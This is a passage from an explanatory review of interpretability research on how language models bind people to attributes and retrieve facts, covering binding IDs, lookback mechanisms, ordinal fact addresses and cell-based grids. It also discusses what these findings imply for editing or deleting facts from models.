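To find *H*, they first erased the pairing by moving both pairs' tags to the midpoint between them, which reduced the model's accuracy to chance, 50 per cent. They then shifted the people's vectors in a direction *x* and the countries' vectors in a direction *y*, with opposite signs for the two pairs, and measured which combinations restored correct answers. *H* is the second derivative of F(x, y), the average probability of the right answer, taken once with respect to *x* and once with respect to *y*. Only about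 50 of the model's 5,120 dimensions were needed to encode the pairing. Swapping two people's activations within those dimensions swapped their countries, whereas doing so within random subspaces of any size could not swap the pairing without also swapping the people themselves.

The program reads a text by finding every attribute and assigning it to the person whose tag matches best. Feng and colleagues fitted the probes only on simple template sentences, then tested them on short stories and on Spanish translations of those stories. The table compares the probes with the model's own answers to questions. "All six right" is the share of texts with a completely correct list. "Overlap" is the number of facts that appear in both the list and the correct list, divided by the number that appear in either.

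| Text | Probes: all six right | Probes: overlap | Model's answers: all six right | Model's answers: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | 97% | 0.99 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Stories | 55% | 0.90 | 93% | 0.98 |
| Spanish | 26% | 0.78 | 40% | 0.78 |
| Templates, told to answer the opposite | 98% | 0.99 | 7% | 0.49 |
| Stories, told to answer the opposite | 55% | 0.90 | 4% | 0.48 |
| Spanish, model trained to answer wrongly | 9% | 0.68 | 0% | 0.00 |

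In ordinary conditions the probes are no more accurate than the model's own answers, and for stories they are clearly less accurate. They do better when the model is made to answer wrongly. Adding "Always answer the opposite." to the start of the text ruined the answers but left the probes' accuracy unchanged. This is fairly easy to explain, since a model that follows the instruction has to compute the right answer to avoid it. The result in the last row is more impressive. Feng and colleagues trained the model to give wrong answers to questions about Spanish texts, and its answers never matched the truth, but the probes still recovered most of the facts.

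This result means that an experimenter who claims to have deleted a fact should check the model's tags as well as its answers. Even if the model no longer outputs where Alice lives, its activations may still tag her country correctly.

When a text gave people's genders and some contradicted the stereotype for their occupation, the model's answers were biased towards the stereotype. The probes' outputs were biased the same way, but much less. Some of the bias therefore seems to enter when the model pairs entities with attributes, and some when it answers.

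The probes also showed that order is only part of the tag. Feng and colleagues wrote texts that introduced Alice and Bob and then continued: "The latter lives in Germany. The former lives in France." Pairing people and countries purely by order would get every such text wrong, and guessing each pairing would get a quarter right. The probes got 44 per cent right. In most of their errors, they assigned both countries to the same person, perhaps because order and meaning favoured different pairings. With three people, the score often failed to separate the second from the third, although swaps within the same 50 dimensions still worked for them.

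The probes match Alice's country, food and job to the same vector at her name, so changing the tag at "Alice" should reassign all three attributes, while changing the tag at "France" should reassign only the country. An edit meant to affect one attribute should therefore change the tag at that attribute. Feng and colleagues used this arrangement to read bindings, but did not test it by intervening on one of a person's several attributes.

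Feng and Steinhardt found some evidence that tags can also separate facts about one person. Their statements had three parts, such as "Carol from Italy likes arts" and "Carol from Japan likes hunting". Swapping the tags on either the countries or the hobbies took the model from perfect accuracy to zero, and swapping both restored it. Both statements used the same name, so the tags must have distinguished the statements rather than the people. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* describes a richer scheme for such cases, with two coordinates.

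### How networks learn to bind

None of these models had a binding mechanism built in, so each must have acquired one in training. In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) tracked this learning in a small transformer with 38 million parameters. They trained it on programs of 16 assignments followed by a question. A program might contain the lines b = 8, q = b and z = q among many irrelevant ones, then end by querying z, which the network had to trace back through q and b to 8.

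The network learned in three phases. For the first 800 training steps it produced digits roughly at random and was right about 12 per cent of the time. Accuracy then jumped to 56 per cent because the network had learned the shortcut of giving the digit on the first line, or sometimes the second, where long chains tend to start. Much later, accuracy rose past 99 per cent as the network learned to trace the chains. Runs from other random starting points went through the same phases. The final network could follow chains of up to 13 steps as long as the answer was not on one of the first lines, although the training chains had at most four steps.

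Wu and colleagues used patching to show how the tracing works. They changed the digit at the start of a chain and tracked where the new digit turned up. It moved from line to line through the middle layers, carried by a few attention heads, one of which handled two different steps of the chain. At the token after each equals sign, they found 10 directions that held the digit and 26 that held the letter it belonged to. Swapping only the digit's directions changed the answer as predicted in 92 per cent of cases, and swapping only the letter's directions did so in 87 per cent. The digit and its letter were therefore stored in the same vector but could be edited separately. This looks more like direct binding than like a pair of numbered tags, since the vector at the digit's token also identifies the letter.

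The network still used the old shortcut when the answer was on the first line, copying the answer straight to the end of the program in the earliest layers. The tracing mechanism took over only where the shortcut failed. When the first line assigned a digit directly to the letter in the question, the answer seemed to travel by both routes, so deleting such a fact could mean blocking both.

Wu and colleagues also looked for a table of every letter and its current value at the end of each line of the program. Their best probe recovered the whole table only 9 per cent of the time, and individual values 31 per cent of the time. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) reports a similar result for a much larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, which did not store the contents of all the boxes in a story at the final token. If these results are typical, models have no central list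 from which to delete a fact, and the information stays at the tokens where it appeared until the model needs it to answer a question.

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, asked what makes a network develop tags. They trained networks from scratch on sequences of the form "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the correct next word is "tall". The sequences used arbitrary tokens in new pairings, so a network could not succeed by memorising the pairings.

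To test for binding IDs, Li and Webb averaged the activations at the final word over many sequences with a question about the first pair, and separately over many with a question about the second. They then subtracted one average from a new sequence's activations and added the other. If the network used a tag, this swap should make it answer with the other entity's attribute. They estimated the averages on half of the entities and tested on the other half, so the tag had to work for words that weren't used to measure it. They call the share of answers that switched the *flip rate*.

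The flip rate depended heavily on the training data. It was 23 per cent with a vocabulary of five tokens and at or near 100 per cent with larger vocabularies. It was also 100 per cent when any token could serve as an entity or an attribute, but fell to 44 per cent when each token appeared in only one of the two roles. Architecture made no such difference, and a plain multilayer perceptron, which has no attention, also reached 100 per cent. Li and Webb conclude that varied data pushes networks towards tags more than the transformer's design does, because variety makes it harder to rely on associations between particular words.

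The result for fixed roles is puzzling given Feng and Steinhardt's. In ordinary language, "Alice" is nearly always an entity and "France" is rarely a person's name, yet LLaMA's tags switched almost perfectly. Perhaps the variety of natural text outweighs the fixed roles, but Li and Webb's experiments on small networks can't show whether it does. Their test also can't distinguish a tag from a position, because every sequence had the same five places. The "first pair" was always the first two tokens, so a network that recorded only position would have produced the same flips.

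The kind of training data may matter as well as its variety. *Seeing to Generalize* (2026) compared models trained only on text with models trained on images and text. The text-only models all bound items by position. In the models trained on images, information about an object's colour moved into the object's tokens, much as the letter moved into the option in Feng and Steinhardt's multiple-choice task. Editing the order tags could therefore change which attribute one model assigns to which entity, but have no effect on another model that gives the same answers.

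## How does a model find the right fact when it is asked a question?

The tags on "Alice" and "France" affect an answer only if the model reads them when it is asked a question. The question names Alice, "France" may be hundreds of tokens back, and the model must produce the answer at the last token of the prompt. Attention heads connect these three positions. Cutting one connection will not remove a fact that the model can also reach through another, so removing a fact requires knowing how the positions are connected.

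### An early circuit

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, traced one such connection from end to end in Llama-7B. Their texts put objects in seven boxes, as in "The apple is in box F, the computer is in Box Q", and ended with "Box F contains the". They replaced the signal passing from one head to another with the signal from a text with random boxes and objects, and looked for the replacements that most reduced the probability of the right object. After pruning, this left 72 attention heads in four groups:

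1. At the first mention of Box F, heads in early layers gather information about that statement.
2. At the second mention, in the question, heads copy this information from the first.
3. At the last token, heads copy it from the question's mention of the box.
4. Further heads at the last token use it to find "apple" in the list, and copy the word.

When every attention head except these 72 was fixed at its average output, the model still answered 66 per cent of questions correctly, the same as the full model. With random sets of 72 heads instead, it got almost none right. The heads pass along the position of the statement in the list, rather than the box's letter or the object. The last group of heads then fetches the word "apple" from its own token, not from the box's.

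Further training on arithmetic raised the model's accuracy to 82 per cent, and the same 72 heads still reached 72 or 73 per cent by themselves. But when Prakash and colleagues searched the arithmetic-trained models for circuits from scratch, they found ones of about 175 heads that roughly contained the original, so training had apparently added heads to a circuit that already worked.

### Lookbacks

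A model processes a text before it reads the question, so it cannot select in advance the facts it will need. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, found that models leave information where it is and mark it for later retrieval, a mechanism the paper calls a *lookback*. The model makes two copies of a reference, such as an ordering ID. One copy, the *address*, goes to an earlier token, next to the information worth retrieving, the *payload*. The other copy, the *pointer*, goes to the later token that needs the payload.

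An attention head then matches the pointer in its query to the address in its key. They match if their dot product is large after the head's query and key matrices transform them, so they don't have to be identical. The head attends to the token with the address and copies the payload forward.

The experiments used short stories. Bob fills a bottle with beer, Carla fills a cup with coffee, neither sees what the other does, and the question is what Bob believes the bottle contains. Llama-3-70B-Instruct answers with two lookbacks, one after the other:

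| Layers | What the model does |
|---|---|
| 20–34 | Holds the ordering IDs "first character" at Bob and "first object" at the bottle |
| 33–38 | Holds copies of both at "beer" (the address), beside the ID "first drink" (the payload) |
| By 34 | Copies the IDs of the character and object in the question to the last token (the pointer) |
| 34–52 | Holds "first drink" at the last token, after the pointer has matched the address |
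| 52–56 | Uses "first drink" as a new pointer, finds "beer" and copies the word |

The first lookback identifies which drink the question is about, and the second retrieves the drink itself. Prakash and colleagues separated the two steps by copying the last token's activations from a story whose correct answer was "tea", its first drink, into a story whose correct answer was "coffee", its second. When they patched after layer 56, the model answered "tea". When they patched between layers 34 and 52, it answered "beer", the first drink in the coffee story and the right answer to neither question. At those layers, the last token must therefore encode the drink's position in the list rather than the word itself.

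The pointer and the address come from the same source, so some edits have no visible effect. When experimenters swapped the ordering IDs at the characters and objects, the pointer and the address both changed and still matched, so the model gave its original answer. The answer switched to the other drink only when they also froze the activations at the drinks, which kept the old address in place while the pointer changed. An edit to the tag at "Alice" can therefore leave the answer unchanged even if the model uses that tag.

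The same thing happened when a story added that Bob could observe Carla's actions. The model then used a third lookback to give Bob some of Carla's knowledge. Between layers 24 and 31, patching both the sentence about observing and the question worked, but patching only one of them had no effect because it left the other copy unchanged.

Each of these experiments used 80 pairs of two-character stories that the model already answered correctly. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) provides separate evidence that models look back to where a fact was stated. It reports a test with two entities, each with one colour in reality and another in a painting. A probe at one entity's token read that entity's colours only slightly better than the other's, by 0.07 in a Qwen model and 0.09 in a Pythia model, and about 16 sentences of filler erased the difference. Deleting a colour from the entity's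 token may therefore have little effect, since the model rereads the colour where the text stated it.

### Position, name and answer

With two characters, "first" and "second" are easy to tell apart. Gur-Arieh and colleagues asked what happens with 20 pairs, and found that models retrieve attributes in three ways at once:

- The *positional* mechanism looks for a statement by its place in the list.
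- The *lexical* mechanism looks for the statement that contains the name in the question.
- The *reflexive* mechanism uses a pointer that comes from the answer's own token and leads back to it.

In ordinary text all three give the same answer, so the experimenters designed pairs of texts in which the three give different answers. The first text says that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and asks what Tim loves. The second says that Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and asks what Ann loves. The experimenters took the activations at the last token of the second text, just before the model retrieves "pie", and patched them into the first.

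| Mechanism | What the patch carries | Answer in the first text |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | The second statement | Jam |
| Lexical | The statement about Ann | Ale |
| Reflexive | A pointer to "pie" | Pie |
| No effect | – | Tea |

The answer "pie" is ambiguous because the patch might have carried the answer itself. To check, the experimenters used a second text whose answer, such as "cod", didn't occur in the first. The model relied on position instead of outputting "cod". When they patched one layer later, the model did output the second text's answer, so the activations at the earlier layer had held only a pointer to the answer.

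Some questions need the reflexive mechanism. To answer "Who loves tea?", the model has to pick up a pointer to Tim from the token "tea" in the text and then follow it. It can't look for a name marked with "tea", because "tea" comes after Tim's name. Accordingly, models relied on the reflexive mechanism when the answer came first in its statement, on the lexical mechanism when it came last, and on both when it came in the middle.

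The experiments covered nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, on two tasks. Two of the models also did all ten tasks, which included people performing music and chemists filling flasks. Results were consistent: position almost entirely determined the answer for the first and last of the 20 statements, but accounted for only about 20 per cent of the model's behaviour in the middle. Many of the remaining answers were attributes from statements close to the one that position indicated. Padding shorter lists with filler to the length of a 20-statement text made little difference, so the number of statements matters more than the number of words.

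Gur-Arieh and colleagues summarised the mixture in a formula. The score of the attribute in statement *i* is

Yᵢ = w_pos · N(i; i_P, σ²) + w_lex · 1{i = i_L} + w_ref · 1{i = i_R}

σ = α(i_P/n)² + β(i_P/n) + γ

Here i_P, i_L and i_R are the statements that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms indicate, and *n* is the number of statements. N is a bell curve centred on i_P, and its width σ depends on i_P's position in the list. 1{…} equals 1 when the condition inside holds and 0 otherwise, so the lexical and reflexive terms each raise the score of exactly one attribute. Their weights vary with i_L and i_R. The experimenters fitted the weights and the width to Gemma-2-2B's answers after patching, across all 8,000 combinations of the three positions.

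On a scale where 1 means identical probabilities, the full formula scored 0.95. A formula that put all the probability on the statement at i_P scored 0.44, less than the 0.5 for spreading it evenly over all the statements. That comparison somewhat understates the role of position, because a bell curve alone, with no lexical or reflexive term, averaged about 0.76. Much of the improvement therefore came from spreading probability around i_P. As expected, removing the reflexive term lowered the score most when the answer came first in its statement, to 0.69, and removing the lexical term lowered it most when the answer came last, to 0.75.

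When filler between the statements lengthened the text to as many as 10,000 tokens, the lexical mechanism weakened and the positional information became less precise, especially for the earlier statements. The mix of mechanisms can also vary between inputs to the same model. *Shifting Mechanisms* (2026) therefore repeats the patching over many samples and compares models by the ratio of positional answers to lexical and reflexive ones.

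### Addresses that count facts

The order part of the signal turns out to have a simple geometry. Yufa Zhou studied it in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* by asking a model two questions about the same list, such as what Alice eats and what Bob eats, and comparing the activations at the last token. Zhou's *ordinal addressing hypothesis* is that at some intermediate layer

h(C, q) = c_C + a_p + ε

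Here *h* is the residual stream at the last token for text C and question *q*. The term c_C is the same for all questions about that text, *p* is the place, in order of mention, of the fact that the question asks about, and ε is a small remainder. The vector a_p, called the *fact address*, is the same for every text. In later layers the model answers with whatever the text states at place *p*.

If this is right, switching from a question about the first fact to one about the second always changes the activations by a₂ − a₁, whoever the people are. Zhou calls the average of this change over many texts the *ordinal vector*. With new names, the change had a cosine of 0.93 with the ordinal vector in Qwen2.5-7B, 0.88 in Gemma-3-4B and 0.92 in Llama-3.1-8B, where 1 means the same direction. Stating the two facts in the opposite order reversed the change, giving cosines of −0.93, −0.82 and −0.85.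 The cosines had the same signs in eleven other models.

Fact addresses explained 66 per cent of the variation between questions in Qwen, 49 per cent in Llama and 29 per cent in Gemma, so a substantial part of it remained unexplained. The identity of the person in the question, averaged over texts, explained none of it. When Zhou compared texts with the same four names, however, the named person explained nearly all of it at the first layer.

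A stronger test added the ordinal vector to a new text with four facts. If the text begins "Petra eats the buckwheat" and "Freya eats the amaranth", adding the vector that points from the first fact to the second should make the model answer "amaranth" to a question about Petra. The table gives the percentage of answers that moved to the intended fact.

| Intervention | Qwen | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
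| Ordinal vector, new lists | 84.1 | 53.9 | 36.2 |
| Random vector of the same length | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| The model's own activations for the other question | 96.9 | 96.4 | 91.9 |
| Whole activations from another text | 80.9 | 72.0 | 51.3 |
| Ordinal vector, short paragraphs | 44.5 | 42.4 | 14.0 |

The fourth row comes from replacing the activations at the last token with those from a question about a different text. The model then usually answered with the fact at the same position in its own text, and rarely with the other text's answer. This suggests that the activations at this layer encode the fact's position, which the model uses to retrieve the fact from its own text. Vectors computed from the question without the facts never worked, and vectors from a bare list of names worked at most 3.9 per cent of the time.

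The vector also worked in Qwen models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Its success rate ranged from 35 to 84 per cent and did not improve with model size. Models without instruction training showed the same geometry, though the vector changed fewer answers in the untuned Llama and Gemma.

The address encodes a fact's place in the order of facts, rather than a name's place in the order of names or a distance in words. In "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear", Carol is the third name but belongs to the second fact. When models were asked about names like Carol, their activations were closer to the address for the fact's place than to the address for the name's place in 99.2 per cent of cases in Qwen and 96.2 per cent in both Gemma and Llama. A vector chosen by the order of facts changed the answer as intended in 65.3 per cent of cases in Qwen, 34.0 per cent in Gemma and 12.1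 per cent in Llama, while a vector chosen by the order of names never did. When filler text made order and distance predict different answers, the models' answers matched the prediction from order more often, by 72 percentage points in Qwen, 59 in Gemma and 28 in Llama.

After "Alice loves Bob. Carol loves David", the questions "Whom does Alice love?" and "Who loves Bob?" concern the same fact but ask for different *slots*, the person loved and the person who loves. An address for each combination of fact and slot explained 82 per cent of the variation between questions in Qwen, 65 per cent in Gemma and 70 per cent in Llama, while the identity of the person again explained nothing. Adding separate vectors for the fact and the slot explained nearly as much, at 77, 58 and 63 per cent. In Qwen, interventions that changed the fact moved 82 per cent of answers to the intended person, those that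 changed the slot moved 52 per cent, and those that changed both moved 79 per cent. The corresponding rates were 49, 65 and 54 per cent in Gemma, and 22, 34 and 34 per cent in Llama.

Like the tags, the addresses do not specify the relation. A model uses the same addresses for what people eat, own, visit, play and do for work. In Qwen, a vector measured on one relation moved 70 per cent of answers about another, compared with 72 per cent for a vector measured on the relation being asked about.

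One of Zhou's texts says that Alice eats the apple and carries the pear, and that Bob eats the plum and carries the peach. The hypothesis predicts that adding a vector that changes the person and a vector that changes the relation can lead to the wrong address. Suppose the addresses of the four facts, in the order the text states them, lie on a line at 0, 1, 2 and 4. Starting from what Alice eats, at 0, changing the person adds 2 and changing the relation adds 1. The sum is 3, but what Bob carries is at 4. If the text states Bob's two facts in the opposite order, changing the person adds 4, so the sum is 5, but what Bob carries is at 2.

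Zhou found that a single vector changing person and relation together reached the right fact more often than the sum of separate vectors for each. The success rates were 68.5 per cent against 43.8 per cent in Qwen, 57.1 against 44.0 in Gemma, and 26.0 against 18.8 in Llama. Rescaling the sum to the right length made it perform worse. The difference between the joint vector and the sum had a cosine of 0.47, 0.38 and 0.46 in the three models with the direction predicted from fact addresses, compared with −0.02 when the addresses were shuffled. Addresses therefore explain only part of the interaction between person and relation.

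Vectors measured with these facts in one arrangement also usually failed after the facts were rearranged. In Qwen, a vector for changing the person worked in only 9.0 per cent of cases when it was the one measured for the same questions in the old arrangement, but in 69.7 per cent when it was chosen by the facts' new positions. For changing the relation, the rates were 22.6 and 61.6 per cent. Gemma showed the same pattern at lower rates. In Llama, changing the relation hardly ever worked, even with the model's own activations for the other question.

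With four facts, the addresses span three dimensions, which account for 69 per cent of the change between questions in Qwen, 33 per cent in Gemma and 52 per cent in Llama. A random three-dimensional subspace accounts for about 0.1 per cent. In lists of eight, neighbouring addresses get closer together along the list, until the last gap is 44, 13 and 25 per cent of the first, respectively. Noise in the activations is then more likely to make the model retrieve a neighbouring fact. How isolated an address was predicted how often a vector reached it, with an R² of 0.82, and the first fact was the easiest to reach. This gives a geometric explanation for the near misses that Gur-Arieh and colleagues saw in the middle of their lists. Deleting the later facts from a text barely moved the earlier addresses.

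The ordinal vector works only in a narrow band of layers, from block 18 to 22 of 28 in Qwen. In Gemma, its success rate fell from 44 per cent at block 22 to zero at block 23. For a few layers after the band, copying in whole activations from another text still selects a place in the list. In later layers, those activations begin to carry the other text's answer. Gemma at one point replied "baked apple crumble", which combines the first word of the other text's answer, "baked trout", with its own answer, "apple crumble".

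To see when this mechanism develops, Zhou also tested ten checkpoints of the open model OLMo-2-7B, saved at different points in its training. After 5 billion tokens, reversing the facts left the vector pointing the same way, with a cosine of 0.98, as if it represented the people rather than their places. The cosine was 0.25 after 17 billion tokens and −0.61 after 42 billion, when the model could answer only half the questions. The sequence of layers, from shared address to answer, took much longer to form. All three stages first appeared together after 839 billion tokens, and only the finished model had them in one unbroken sequence.

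These results come from short paragraphs and lists of two to eight facts. In a list of 20, models also use names and answers to retrieve facts, so the claim that they find facts by order and not by name holds best for short texts.

### When the text changes a fact

Facts stated early in a text often change later in it. A model could update its record as it reads, or keep the old record and work out the change when it is asked a question. Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, tested this with a text about three boxes that hold a rabbit, a sock and a toy. The model then reads an instruction to swap the contents of Box R and Box S, followed by a question about what Box R contains.

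On their account, the model keeps the original pairs unchanged and applies the swap as a rule when it reaches the question. If the two boxes have binding IDs *i* and *j*, the rule turns *i* into *j* and *j* into *i*. The model then retrieves the sock from the sentence that put it in Box S. Patching experiments supported this by showing that information about the sock went directly from its original token to the answer, without passing through Box R after the swap. Patching the last token also changed the answer more than patching the end of the swap sentence did.

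In Gemma-2-9B, 38 of the 672 attention heads were enough for 89 per cent accuracy, compared with 100 per cent for the full model. One group of these heads determines which position in the text the model reads from. Oh and Demberg took this group's attention pattern from a second text, which had different objects and the first two boxes in the opposite order, and imposed it on the original text. The score of the original text's object at the position selected in the second text rose by 6.79. In a control where both texts had the same box order, the score of the second text's own answer rose by only 0.26.

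They then tested whether these heads match binding IDs. Shifting the queries from one ID to the other redirected the heads' strongest attention in 47 per cent of cases, and shifting the keys did so in 31 per cent. Shifting both, which should restore the match, redirected it in 12 per cent, close to the 6 per cent for a random shift. The pattern was much weaker in Gemma-3-12B. In two Llama models, shifting the keys had most of the effect and the two shifts did not cancel, so an edit to the pointer that works in one model family may fail in another.

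A model that applies changes only when it reaches the question shouldn't have a complete updated record anywhere. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, by Tang, Zhao and colleagues, reports results that agree with this. They worked mainly with CodeLlama-13B, on texts that put objects into seven boxes, moved them and took them out. Probes at the last token identified the contents of the box in the question with nearly 90 per cent accuracy, but located the objects across all the boxes less than 30 per cent of the time, so that token did not hold the contents of all the boxes. The model seemed to gather all the relevant statements in parallel, and did not work through the changes one after another in successive layers.

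For "Put the watch into Box 1", the model used a circuit similar to the one for the original list. Most of the heads that bound the object to the box were different, but they did the same job, and the model passed on both kinds of position in the same subspace.

"Remove the jar from Box 2" worked differently. The model marks the word "jar" in that sentence with a tag that lowers the jar's chances of being the answer. The tag that matters is at the object and does not depend on the box. In the original dataset this is harmless, because each object is in only one box. Tang and colleagues therefore wrote texts in which it should cause mistakes:

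| Text | Mistake | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the hat from Box 0, when the hat is in Box 3 | Omits the hat from Box 3 | 84% | 49% |
| Remove the pill from Box 0, when Box 3 also has a pill | Omits the pill from Box 3 | 56% | 27% |
| Remove the peach from Box 1, then put it in Box 0 | Omits the peach from Box 0 | 62% | 1% |

In the first two kinds of text, erasing the tag at one layer brought the missing object back in 59 to 74 per cent of the failures. So the instruction to remove an object had suppressed the original fact but left it in the activations. The suppression can also spread to another box that holds the same thing.

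### Removing a fact that has several routes

The ordinal vector and the patched pointer both change which fact the model retrieves to answer a question. When the vector makes a model answer "amaranth" instead of "buckwheat", it changes the activations at one token and one layer. The sentence about Petra's buckwheat is unchanged, so the model can still use it to answer the next question. An experimenter who saw only the new answer might think the fact had been erased.

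Blocking a route has a different weakness. If an experimenter erased the order information from a question about Alice, the model could still look for her name. Gur-Arieh and colleagues measured a backup of this sort in Gemma-2-2B by stopping the last token from attending to the entity in the question:

| Attention blocked from the last token to | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 98% |
| The entity in the question | 37% |
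| The token after the entity | About 97% |
| Both | 8% |

The token after the entity seems irrelevant when it alone is blocked, but blocking it makes a difference of 29 percentage points once the main route is also blocked. A search that tests components one at a time would miss it, and Oh and Demberg warn that their circuit may omit backup components for this reason.

The attribute's own token looks like a better place to intervene. In the box circuit, the lookbacks and the rebinding circuit, the last heads fetch the answer from that token, however they locate it. Removing "France" there could therefore block several routes to the answer at once. A second person who lives in France would normally have a separate "France" token in another sentence, which the edit would leave in place. But the edit would have to come before any later token copied the information, as happens with the traits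 that Bogdan and Lindsey found on neighbouring characters.

Tang and colleagues came closest to removing a single fact. They used texts in which a new object is put into a box that already holds another. With a probe, they found the directions that marked the new object as present in that box, and they erased those directions at the box's number in the "put" sentence. Doing this in a few early layers made the model leave out the new object but still name the old one. They asked only what the box contained, so the model might still have given the right box if asked where the new object was.

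## How are several entities and several relations kept apart?

Most of the experiments described so far used texts that stated one fact about each person. An ordinary story states several, such as where Brad was born, where he lives, which city he loves and which he dislikes. A tag meaning "first person" would mark all four cities as Brad's without separating his birthplace from his home. Numbering the facts would separate them, but it wouldn't show that the first and fifth facts in a text are both about birthplaces.

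### A grid of entities and relations

Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, who had earlier found the ordering ID, propose in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* that models keep two counts. The token of each attribute carries an *entity index*, which follows the order in which the text introduces the entities, and a *relation index*, which follows the order in which it introduces the relations. Together the indices pick out one cell in a grid, so Dai and colleagues call the scheme a *cell-based binding representation*. One of their texts fills the grid like this:

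| | 1: born in | 2: lives in | 3: loves | 4: dislikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Brad | Paris | Houston | London | Detroit |
| 2: Gary | Austin | Berlin | Chicago | Portland |
| 3: James | Hamilton | Split | Atlanta | Dallas |

They generated such texts for five domains (cities, countries, jobs, objects and personal relationships), had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the bare statements as short stories, and gave the stories to Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B.

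Dai and colleagues found the grid in the activations using *partial least squares* regression, which finds a few directions along which two sets of measurements vary together. Here the two sets were the activations *h* at the attributes' tokens, with 4,096 numbers each, and the pair of indices for each token, such as (1, 2) for "Houston". The regression gives a matrix *W* that reduces *h* to a few coordinates *Wh*, from which a linear formula predicts both indices. Two to five coordinates were enough for an almost perfect fit. The signal was strongest in the middle layers, around layer 15 of Llama's 32. When they plotted the first two coordinates, the attributes spread out by entity in one direction and by relation in another.

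The relation index follows the relation rather than the attribute's place in the list of facts about its entity. "Berlin" keeps the index for "lives in" even when the text mentions Gary's home before his birthplace. Dai and colleagues tested this by shuffling the order of the facts about the second and third entities and keeping the original labels. A projection fitted to the shuffled texts predicted the indices in the original texts with an R² of about 0.8, and a projection fitted to the original texts did about as well on the shuffled ones. The indices were also easy to recover from 13 other arrangements, including ones in which the entities had different sets of relations.

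Dai and colleagues also argue that the activations record the order of the cells, not exact numbers, because the regression worked nearly as well when they relabelled the indices as 1, 3, 9, 27 or as 1, 5, 30, 100. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because with only four relations, a linear formula with enough coordinates can assign almost any four numbers to them. The test would have been more convincing if a scrambled labelling, such as 3, 1, 4, 2, had failed.

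### Moving attributes and questions around the grid

A regression shows only that the indices are present. To test whether the models use them, Dai and colleagues asked analogy questions such as "given like Sean to Perm, Jose to?" If the text says that Sean lives in Perm and Jose lives in Berlin, the answer is Berlin. The question never names the relation, so the model has to get it from the example. They chose this form because a model could answer "Jose is now living in?" by finding similar words in the text. The test therefore leaves open how far the models depend on the grid when a question does name the relation.

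In their main experiment, they sampled 10,000 points across the plane of the first two coordinates. For each attribute in 50 texts, they shifted its activation towards each point and measured the model's score for that attribute as the answer. The resulting map divided into cells, and each attribute's score was highest near the centre of its own cell and fell smoothly towards the edge, where a neighbouring attribute's score began to rise. Some maps were missing a few cells because two dimensions were too few to separate every pair of neighbours.

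As a control, they disturbed the attributes' activations along the grid's directions and along random ones:

h* = h + αWᵀ(Wh) for the grid

h* = h + αRᵀ(Wh) for a random matrix *R*

Accuracy fell sharply as α grew in the first case but hardly changed in the second. So the models need this small subspace to answer the analogies, and the drop was not a general effect of disturbance.

Steering shows that either index can change without the other. In one text, a table was made in Australia, and a brush was made in China and designed in France. Asked to complete "table to Australia, brush to", the model answers "China". Dai and colleagues took the average difference in grid coordinates between neighbouring relations and added it to the representation of "Australia" in the question. The score for "France" rose and that for "China" fell, as if the example had been about design. Shifting the entity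 index at "brush" instead raised the score of the next entity's attribute. Both shifts also worked at the last token of the question, where the model seems to combine the relation from the example with the entity it has to answer about.

Like adding an ordinal vector, this steering redirects the question and leaves the facts in the text where they were.

### How separable the grid makes a fact

The grid looks promising for removing one fact. Brad's home and Brad's birthplace have separate tokens with different relation indices, so an experimenter could move "Houston" out of its cell without changing "Paris". But Dai and colleagues did not measure how their interventions affected an entity's other facts, such as Brad's birthplace after "Houston" had moved. In the sweep, they recorded the score of the attribute they had moved; in the steering experiments, the original and expected answers;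 and in the control, the accuracy over all questions together.

The effect would depend on the direction of the push. Moving "Houston" one cell to the right would put it in the cell for the city Brad loves, where it might compete with London. Deleting it would require pushing it off the grid, but the sweep covered only the range of the attributes' ordinary coordinates.

The relation index reflects meaning as well as order. Dai and colleagues wrote texts in which Bob works as a coach, serves as an editor, hates being a guard and dislikes being a student. In the grid's subspace, "coach" and "editor" pointed in similar directions, and so did "guard" and "student". Neighbours in a list might resemble each other anyway, so the researchers also tried texts in which the first three relations, or the last three, were similar in meaning, and the groups changed as expected. A random projection showed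 much less of this structure.

Because "coach" and "editor" are separate tokens, editing one vector needn't alter the other, but it could still cause an error at retrieval. If an experimenter removed "coach" and then asked what Bob works as, the question would still point to that part of the grid, and the nearest remaining attribute would probably be "editor". The model could then wrongly answer "editor".

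It is also unclear how regular the grid is. On an exact grid, the effects of changing the person and changing the relation would simply add. In *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, adding separate vectors for the two changes produced the right fact less often than using a single joint vector. The difference between Dai and colleagues' results and Zhou's may partly come from the scoring. Dai and colleagues counted a rise in the expected answer's score, which can happen even when another answer scores higher, while Zhou required the complete answer.

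### Transfer between domains

Dai and colleagues found that a projection fitted to one domain, such as cities, often predicted the indices poorly in another, such as jobs. They improved the predictions with a *translation vector*. For each cell, they subtracted the average activation in the second domain from the average in the first, and added the difference to the second domain's activations before applying the projection. Random vectors did worse, and so did a general linear map between the domains. Dai and colleagues conclude that the domains have grids of the same form at different places in activation space.

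The evidence for this is limited because each cell has its own translation vector. Choosing the vector for entity 2 and relation 3 requires already knowing that the attribute belongs in that cell. Adding the vector moves the cell's average in one domain exactly onto the matching average in the other, where the projection already works. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that the vectors may contain some of the index information. In some transfers, such as from objects to cities, the vector alone predicted the indices worse than the untranslated activations, so the index information in the vectors cannot fully explain the results. A single vector for each pair of domains would be a stronger test.

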